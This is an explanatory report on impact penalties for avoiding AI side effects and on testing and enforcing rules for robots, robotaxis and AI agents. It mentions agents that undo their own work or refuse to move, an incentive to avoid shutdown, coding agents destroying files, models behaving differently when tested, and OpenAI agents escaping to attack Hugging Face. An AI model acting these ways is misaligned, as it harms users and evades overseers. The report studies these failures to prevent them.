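Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first failure with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. Nobody can put an eaten dish back on the belt, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish away from the customer.

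In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves this, because the agent is penalised only once for lifting the vase. But suppose an agent must open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A program that predicts the breakage penalises the agent when it opens the door. At the next step, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Weld and Etzioni's restore would have made the agent close it.

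Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* why neither answer is right in general. An agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, like the open door, and keep the effects the task was meant to achieve, like the rescued vase. They found no baseline that distinguished the two. Doing so would probably require knowing why somebody wanted the task done, and impact measures were supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

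Doing nothing may not be safe, since a car that stops steering on a winding road crashes. If damage is measured against the result of doing nothing, spilling coffee over the seats of that car counts as no damage.

Lindner and colleagues add that many environments are sensitive to small disturbances. A robot that delays a pedestrian by three seconds may make her miss a bus, which changes the rest of her day. As the robot gets better at predicting such consequences, its measured impact grows, until its best option is to stay in the depot. If the engineers lower λ to get it moving, the penalty may become too weak to prevent real damage.

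### Keeping later tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The paper's agent earns a bonus for every possible later task it could still complete. A task that would take n steps adds γⁿ to the bonus, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a task 10 steps away adds 0.90 and an impossible one adds nothing.

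On its own, this bonus would also make the agent take the customer's sushi, to keep sushi tasks possible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imagined second agent that has done nothing since the start. If the second agent would need m steps for the same later task, the task contributes γ to the power of n or m, whichever is larger. Once the customer has eaten the sushi in the imagined world, the second agent can never complete a sushi task, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere, provided the result of every action is certain.

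The experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, an agent collected two coins and could trap two boxes against walls on the way. An ordinary agent trapped both boxes. So did an agent given a bonus for reversibility, because collecting a coin was already irreversible. The future-task agent trapped neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A version that used a neural network to approximate it averaged 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for the ordinary agent. The approximate version took the sushi an average of 0.64 times per run without the imagined second agent and 0.05 times with it.

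This method compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. That gives the agent a reason to close the front door, but it can also make the agent undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues proposed to prevent this by rewarding the agent for as long as the finished task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off.

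### From gridworlds to SafeLife

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, rescuing a vase and then undoing the rescue, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The full version of AUP passed all five tests. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three, and relative reachability failed the off switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed those two failures to the baseline that relative reachability used and to the fact that it counted only losses. They expected it to pass both tests if it used the same baseline and way of counting as AUP.

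These worlds have only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, but disturbing them does not affect the score. The test separately measures how much the agent disturbs them, compared with how the grid would have developed without the agent.

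Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This helped somewhat when nothing but the agent moved. On a removal task, a penalty of 1.0 per cell cut damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 0.76 to 0.70.

On levels that also contained yellow patterns, which keep growing at random, the same method led the agent to keep destroying new growth to restore the starting state. With a penalty of 0.5, this raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. A gardening robot trained this way might pull up seedlings.

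Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced by compressing each view of the grid into one number. The table compares AUP with an ordinary agent.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns amid random growth | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |
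| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |

The first row shows that avoiding damage doesn't have to reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn. Results in the other rows vary widely. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the same levels they used for training. AUP was also sensitive to its settings. It did poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, which surprised the researchers, and with a large enough λ the agent stopped moving.

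### Asking people and learning from corrections

People can usually say at once whether they mind a change, so a robot could ask them, but it is hard to keep it from asking too often. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018 that an agent first look for a plan that changes nothing it is unsure about, and ask which things it may change only if no such plan exists. A pavement robot would go round a bicycle where it could, and call an operator only if the bicycle blocked the whole path.

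Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another method, in which the agent learns from feedback what people dislike and then gives up some performance, up to a fixed limit, to avoid it. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the company allows 10 per cent more time, the robot can choose the least splashy route that takes up to 22 minutes. They say the method doesn't suit safety-critical harm, because the task takes priority. In this example, the robot couldn't take a 23-minute route, however much damage that would prevent.

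People can also correct a robot without answering questions. In earlier research, they pushed the robot's arm, and the robot treated the push as evidence of what they wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets them rearrange the scene. Sliding a glass out of the arm's way shows the robot which object matters, while a push on the arm might not. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has the agent choose which kind of feedback to request in which situations, and reports fewer side effects in four simulated settings.

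Shah and colleagues found that an agent can infer what people care about from the state of its surroundings when it starts, without any feedback. If a vase stands intact in a busy room, people must have been walking round it, so they probably care about it. The same inference would also lead the agent to protect litter that nobody has picked up yet. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to make agents interfere with changes other people make, because it relies on the starting state.

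But an agent has to learn to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small language-model agents on examples of mistakes. When a later task didn't make clear which contact the user meant, no version of the agent asked.

### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Language models learn from their training text that people mind broken vases, which the SafeLife agents had no way of learning. This training isn't enough to prevent damage, since the coding agents that Chen and colleagues tested destroyed files while completing their tasks. Researchers have therefore begun to adapt impact penalties to language models.

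*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which score each proposed action and can be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. After every step, the program adjusts λ to keep violations near a target rate. Training with a damage budget adjusts its penalty in much the same way, but here the adjustment continues while the agent works, so λ can rise again if the reward for a new violation outweighs the penalty.

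Overman and Bayati tested an agent in a text adventure game. With no penalty, it committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward stayed about the same (55.5 against 54.0). With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward fell to 39.5. They also kept violations close to the target in a coding test.

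Their method needs a default action that does no harm and feedback on whether each action was a violation. It controls the long-run rate of violations, so they don't recommend relying on it to prevent rare catastrophes. It also covers only part of the original aim. In the game, each overseer watched for a particular kind of wrong, such as dishonesty, and the program counted violations from a fixed list of categories, so damage nobody had thought of could still go unnoticed.

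*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, 43.9 per cent caused harm. A penalty for harming the absent team cut this to 24.1 per cent, but the share of requested favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. An automatic check that reported downstream errors helped agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to carry them out. The company could give its scheduling agent similar feedback by showing it which routes and invoices each change has broken.

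### What deployed systems use instead

Formal impact measures seem to be used only in research. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their systems, so one of them may be using such a measure, but the published rules for leading models don't include any such calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic instead ask their models in writing to consider how reversible an action is.

One likely reason is the amount of computation required. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a robot with 1,000 possible positions among 20 breakable objects has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. AUP needs far fewer calculations, but someone still has to choose the baseline and λ, and a poor choice can make a robot behave worse than one with no penalty.

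Permissions, backups and spending limits are simpler tools that contain damage nobody foresaw. *Small agents should know what their tools do* lists two recent guards for language-model agents. Progent applies least privilege to each use of a tool, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies how to stop small agents repeating failed actions, warns that a more persistent agent may do more damage than one that gets stuck. It therefore still recommends limiting steps and asking for confirmation before actions with side effects.

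The company can also use a crude impact measure as an alarm. Each pavement robot could photograph a garden when it arrives and when it leaves, and a program could send any pair of photos that differ to a member of staff. Because the program compares the garden with its starting state, it will raise a false alarm whenever a cat walks off the lawn, but the member of staff can dismiss that at a glance. If the engineers made the same comparison part of the robot's reward, the robot would have an incentive to stop the cat from leaving.

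## Testing compliance and enforcing it from outside

The delivery company's engineers write the rules, build the checkers and read the logs, so the town that issued the permit may reasonably want evidence from someone else. The town can ask for test results before the robots go out and penalise violations afterwards.

### Searching for violations

Robots mostly behave well on ordinary streets, so a tester who follows them there will see few violations. Testers therefore use scenario search, also called falsification, to find the conditions in which a machine breaks a rule. The tester describes a type of scene with a few adjustable quantities, runs it in a simulator and calculates the robustness margin. A search program then keeps changing the quantities in whichever direction lowers the margin, until the margin falls below zero.

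Suppose a pavement robot must stay at least half a metre from people. In the test scene, a child steps out from behind a parked car. The program can vary how far ahead the child appears and how slippery the ground is. The robot travels at 6 km/h, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 m/s² on dry ground or 1 m/s² on wet leaves.

| Run | Child appears at | Ground | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m | Dry | +2.31 m |
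| 2 | 2.5 m | Dry | +0.81 m |
| 3 | 2.5 m | Wet leaves | +0.11 m |
| 4 | 2.3 m | Wet leaves | −0.09 m |

The first three runs all pass, so a plain pass or fail result would not have helped the program choose the next test. Using the margin, it finds a violation on the fourth run. Picking distances at random between 2 and 20 metres, with wet leaves half the time, would have taken about 90 runs on average.

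A violation can be informative even if the robot couldn't have avoided it at the speed it was travelling. If the child appears 1 metre ahead, a robot at 6 km/h can't keep its distance even on dry ground, but a robot at 3 km/h would have done so with 8 centimetres to spare. The company learns from this that its robots pass parked cars too fast, which it would miss if engineers discarded the result as unfair.

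In 2022, Sun and colleagues applied this kind of search to traffic law with a program called LawBreaker. It tested whether Apollo, the driving software that REDriver later corrected, obeyed China's traffic laws, and found 14 violations and 173 test cases that caused accidents. Earlier test generators had mostly checked whether the car reached its destination without a collision, so a car that ran a red light on an empty road would have passed.

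With many rules, the search program also needs a way to decide which run was worst. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that tests driving against a rulebook, uses an "error value", the sum of the weights of all the rules a car broke. In its example, a collision weighs 2³ (8) and too little clearance on the right weighs 2⁰ (1), so a run with both scores 9. If two rules ranked in between weigh 4 and 2, breaking all three lesser rules scores 7, which is still less than a collision alone. The score ignores severity, so a car that passes a centimetre too close scores the same as one that passes half a metre too close. To tell them apart, the tester also has to look at the margins.

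*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft formal descriptions of the scenes. This should save a good deal of work, but the drafts need the same checking as machine-translated traffic rules.

A violation in a simulator may not happen on a street. In 2020 Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated test cases on a track with a real self-driving car. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the cases that had been unsafe in simulation were unsafe again, and 93.3 per cent of the safe ones stayed safe. They could run only a small number of cases on the track, but the result suggests that simulators should be used to choose what to test rather than to decide whether a machine passes.

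### How many clean trips are enough

Scenario search can show that a robot sometimes breaks a rule, but not how often, because the conditions it finds might occur daily or once in ten years. To estimate the rate, the company has to count violations on ordinary trips.

Suppose the town wants to know that the robots break a rule on fewer than one trip in 10,000. If the true rate is p, and trips are independent, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

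(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean trips, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trips, which would take 60 days if the company's twenty robots make 500 trips a day between them.

A single violation in those 30,000 trips raises the bound to about one in 6,300. The company would then need about 47,000 trips, with no second violation, to meet the town's target. It can't discard that result and start a new count, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of having no violations, so a company that tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. The town should therefore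 ask for the results of every attempt.

The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent and resemble future ones. If the robots repeat the same 60 routes and always behave the same way on each, 30,000 trips amount to only 60 tests, and the bound is 5 per cent of routes. A company that makes 15,000 trips a month and updates its software every month never reaches 30,000 on one version. It can carry over some evidence from the old version, but only for behaviour that the update didn't affect.

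Most trips don't test most rules. If one trip in 1,000 encounters a school bus that has stopped to let children off, 30,000 trips without a violation include only about 30 such buses. The tester then knows only that the van illegally passes fewer than about one stopped bus in ten. For rare situations, the company has to count encounters rather than trips, and stage enough of them on a track or in a simulator.

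The same bound applies to the scheduling agent. If the agent stays within its scope in all of 3,000 sampled jobs, the company could say that it exceeds its scope in fewer than one job in 1,000, provided it behaves the same way in tests as at work. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models don't, so the company should take part of its sample from real jobs without marking them as tests.

Even a very low violation rate produces many violations in a large fleet. In November 2026 Waymo said its driverless taxis were serving "over half a million trips each week", according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). If a fleet of that size broke a rule on one trip in 10,000, it would break it 50 times a week, or 2,600 times a year. A person who makes 1,000 trips a year at the same rate would break it once a decade. Even if a fleet does well in testing before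 deployment, the authorities will therefore still have many violations to deal with afterwards.

### A U-turn that nobody could ticket

Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025) reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo in September 2025 after seeing it make the turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because state law let them ticket only a driver or operator for a moving violation, and the car had neither. They told Waymo about the mistake instead.

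California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that a traffic ticket counts against a person's driving licence, which a car doesn't have. Parking tickets attach to the vehicle instead, so cities have been able to issue Waymo many of them. City data that Gazetteer SF obtained for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) show 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026.

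The rise doesn't show that the cars are parking worse, because Waymo also made far more trips. The types and locations of the violations are more useful. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that 2,038 of the tickets were for stopping in spaces set aside for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. One stretch of kerb near Pier 39 accounted for 577. A human driver ticketed there twice would probably stop parking there, and one corrected entry in a map could have kept the whole fleet away. In Austin, Texas, 64 of 83 citations involved tow-away zones, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*.

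The San Francisco fines came to $957,008 over about 80 weeks, or roughly $12,000 a week. Waymo makes half a million trips a week nationwide. Even if only a tenth of them were in San Francisco, the fines would come to 24 cents a trip, which is too little to make a taxi company give up a convenient kerb. Waymo says it pays the tickets and is working on its cars' parking.

### California's notices of noncompliance

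California had already passed a law to close the gap for moving violations, Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024. The DMV announced the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer, which for this purpose means the company that makes the driving system. The DMV chose the manufacturer because the manufacturer can correct the behaviour.

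Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer leaves a notice of noncompliance in the car with the registration papers, and may tell the car's remote operator that it is coming. If nobody stopped the car, the officer delivers the notice to the company's address. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the driving endangered others and marked the notice for priority review. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit or have it restricted.

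A company that receives a notice has to report it to the DMV itself, and hiding one would be risky because the police know they issued it. Newspapers usually call the notices tickets, but Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, notes that AB 1777 sets no specific financial penalty. A notice starts a DMV investigation. The agency decides what the company has to correct and can restrict or suspend its permit if the problem continues.

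The regulations also give emergency services more direct control. Companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds, a rule introduced because the hotline jammed during the December 2025 blackout. Local officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company must direct them out within two minutes. That is enough time for a car on an open road, but it may not be for one stuck in a queue. The delivery company's pavement robots could cover only 200 metres in two minutes, so a similar rule for them would need smaller zones or more time.

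An analysis for the California State Assembly explains that in 2023, before these regulations, the DMV's only tool was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When it wanted Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, to run fewer cars, it had to rely on the company agreeing to halve its fleet. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather, which amounts to narrowing their operational design domain from outside.

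There seems to be no public count yet of the notices issued since July, although companies must report them to the DMV. A count would be hard to interpret anyway. If a fleet breaks a rule 50 times a week and officers see one violation in 100, it receives about one notice a fortnight. It would receive twice as many if it broke the rule twice as often, but also if officers saw two violations in 100.

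The company's sensors record far more than officers can see, and California already collects some of this data. During testing, companies must report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. The DMV defines hard braking as deceleration of more than 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and reduces the car's speed by at least 3 m/s. Companies must also report every time a driverless car becomes immobilised, including in regular service. A regulator could also require companies to check their logs against the formal traffic rules and report the results, with auditors checking a random sample. The recorded rate of violations would then not depend on where the police happened to be.

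In CBS News's *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, state senator Dave Cortese, who wants stricter rules, says the regulations might not change much in the short term. Philip Koopman thinks the notices matter mainly as a record. He says in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a documented history lets the DMV act on patterns.

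### Penalties for blocking emergency crews

Cortese's own bill, SB 1246, adds financial penalties to the notices. Newsom signed it around the start of October 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a company will owe up to $10,000 when its driverless vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The money goes to the local authorities, who bear the cost of the obstruction. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, lists other duties in the bill. A company must tell cities where its vehicles are during a system-wide failure, send somebody to the scene to help, and ensure its vehicles can be disabled at a first responder's request.

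*California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) covers the same law, which does not take effect until 1 July 2028. Its 30-minute threshold is also a long time to wait for an ambulance. The car that held one up for 40 minutes during the blackout would have crossed the threshold, but a car that blocked a fire engine for 29 minutes would not. Much shorter delays can matter at a shooting. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymos got in the way of police and emergency crews on their way to one in Austin.

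The threshold probably makes cases easier to prove, since nobody can dismiss half an hour as ordinary traffic. A penalty that started at two minutes, for example, and grew every minute after that would give companies a stronger reason to hurry but also cause more disputes about who was blocking whom.

### The halt to Waymo's freeway driving

California's power to restrict permits was first seriously tested within months. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and seven more in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped through a construction zone while police chased it.

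Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871. It told federal regulators that the cars could enter construction zones by failing to recognise them or by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause is a ranking fault, in which a car detects the cones correctly but still drives between them because its planner gives staying out of a closed lane a lower priority than keeping clear of the traffic beside it.

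Waymo's freeway rides resumed after a software update, starting in Phoenix on 29 July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris, and several officers had to block it with their cars. The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

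On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order became public six days later. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars can still use ordinary streets. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It says nobody was hurt in the construction zones and no car hit anything.

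The DMV issued the order six days after the Burlingame incident. It stopped one dangerous kind of driving and left passengers with most of their service. Under its older powers, the DMV would have had to choose between allowing all of Waymo's driverless service and allowing none of it. The notices may have contributed little to the decision. The highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the Interstate 280 incident, and a video with more than 3.3 million views had already spread the news.

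The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) and Potter (2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Neither article gives a number, but by the rule of 3/n, Waymo's cars would need to pass about 3,000 construction zones without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

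Waymo can collect some of them now, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But the specialists make counting harder. If one takes over 50 metres before the cones, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself. Waymo should count each takeover as a failure unless a simulation from the same moment shows that the car would have stopped.

### Recalls and whether the fixes work

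Cars recalled for software faults rarely have to go back to a garage. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars whose software sometimes failed to detect chains and gates, a fault behind at least seven low-speed crashes. The company had finished updating the cars months before the recall. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires manufacturers to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the public of a safety defect even after fixing it.

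A recall can therefore correct every car in the fleet, including those that never broke the rule, which a ticket cannot do. When a court bans one reckless driver, other drivers carry on as before. But a bad fix also reaches every car, and two of Waymo's recent fixes seem to have failed. The cars re-entered construction zones after the summer update. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses. NHTSA is now examining whether that update worked, and most of the violations it is looking at happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

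These failures are consistent with how hard it is to verify a fix for a rare violation. Suppose the old software illegally passed one in every 100 stopped school buses, and an update is meant to cut that to one in 1,000. Even if the update did nothing, the cars might well encounter their next 100 stopped buses without a violation. Engineers need about 300 encounters without a violation to be confident that the rate has improved at all, and about 3,000 to show that it has reached the target. Regulators could ask how many encounters each fix was tested on before they accept it.

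On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other covers officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something then hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision. Waymo had already finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

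Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, one company must obtain authorisation for each self-driving vehicle and is then responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the Act treats it as a traffic infraction. A person in the driver's seat isn't to blame for infractions that happen while the car is driving itself.

The government can order the company to correct the cause, make amends to people it harmed, or pay a penalty, and can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator or falsifying it can be a crime. California spreads similar powers among the police, the DMV, city attorneys and federal regulators, so the British arrangement should make it clearer who has to act. For rules that don't concern injury, the most interesting difference is the order to make amends. If a van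 blocked somebody's drive all morning, a regulator could in principle order the company to make amends to the resident without anyone going to court.

The British system looks better on paper, but California's has been used. The British government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how readily regulators will use it against a popular service.

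### Fines, permits, recalls and liability

Each of these instruments reaches a different part of the problem.

| Instrument | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The cost of one violation | Small beside revenue, and somebody has to see the violation |
| Permit condition | What the whole fleet may do, within days | Works only where the operator needs a permit |
| Recall | The software in every car | The fix may fail, and nobody may notice for months |
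| Liability | Compensation for a victim | Slow, and useless when no one person loses much |

A fine is a soft constraint for a company, which can choose to break the rule and pay. San Francisco could raise its parking fines until parking illegally near Pier 39 was no longer worthwhile for Waymo, but it would have to raise them for residents too, unless the law allowed higher fines for repeated violations by one fleet. A permit condition is closer to a hard constraint, because Waymo can't pay extra to drive on a Californian freeway if its permit doesn't allow it.

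A regulator that uses permit conditions to restrict a whole fleet after a few incidents may also take away journeys that were safer than the ones people make instead. Waymo's crash rates make this a serious objection to suspending the entire service, but a weaker one to barring its cars from freeways, where most of the evidence against them lies. A regulator may also hesitate to use a power that strands thousands of passengers. Narrow restrictions help with this too, because they leave the service running.

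Liability works best when the damaged property has an owner. A resident whose wall is hit by an autonomous van can claim for the repair, and a notice of noncompliance leaves a record that her lawyer can use. But if a drone costs 300 people ten minutes' sleep each, none of them will sue. Cities can sometimes act for them. Santa Monica went to court over Waymo's charging lots and obtained an injunction, although it is suspended while the appeal continues.

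The town could write the consequences of speeding into the delivery company's permit. If the robots break the 4 km/h limit on more than one in 1,000 trips past the school, an employee must walk alongside them on that stretch. The restriction ends after 3,000 trips in which the employee didn't have to step in, which takes a month at 100 trips a day. The company then knows in advance what a violation leads to and how to get the restriction lifted, and the town doesn't have to argue about whether the robots have improved. The town should choose the sample of logs that auditors check, because a company that picks its own will be tempted to leave out the bad days.

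### The suit against OpenAI

Software agents mostly lack even this much outside enforcement. They have no equivalent of a traffic stop, and the developer of a general-purpose agent usually doesn't need an operating permit that a regulator could restrict. A developer can update every copy of a model that runs on its own servers, as Waymo can with its cars, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

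On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported the case in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident, whereas the state took about four months to file this suit, and a judgment could take years.

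The case could establish how much a developer has to foresee. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and a developer running such a test might be expected to plan for an escape. If a court found the safeguards inadequate, it would probably have to describe adequate ones, and other developers could then follow that description. If the parties settle before trial, everyone else may learn much less.

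Because OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, a ruling would also not settle how to divide blame between a developer and its customer, which matters more to the delivery company. If the company's sales agent broke into a competitor's website, a court would have to decide how much was due to the developer's training and how much to the company's instructions, permissions and supervision. The company should keep records of all three, and of the model version it was using, where the agent can't alter them.
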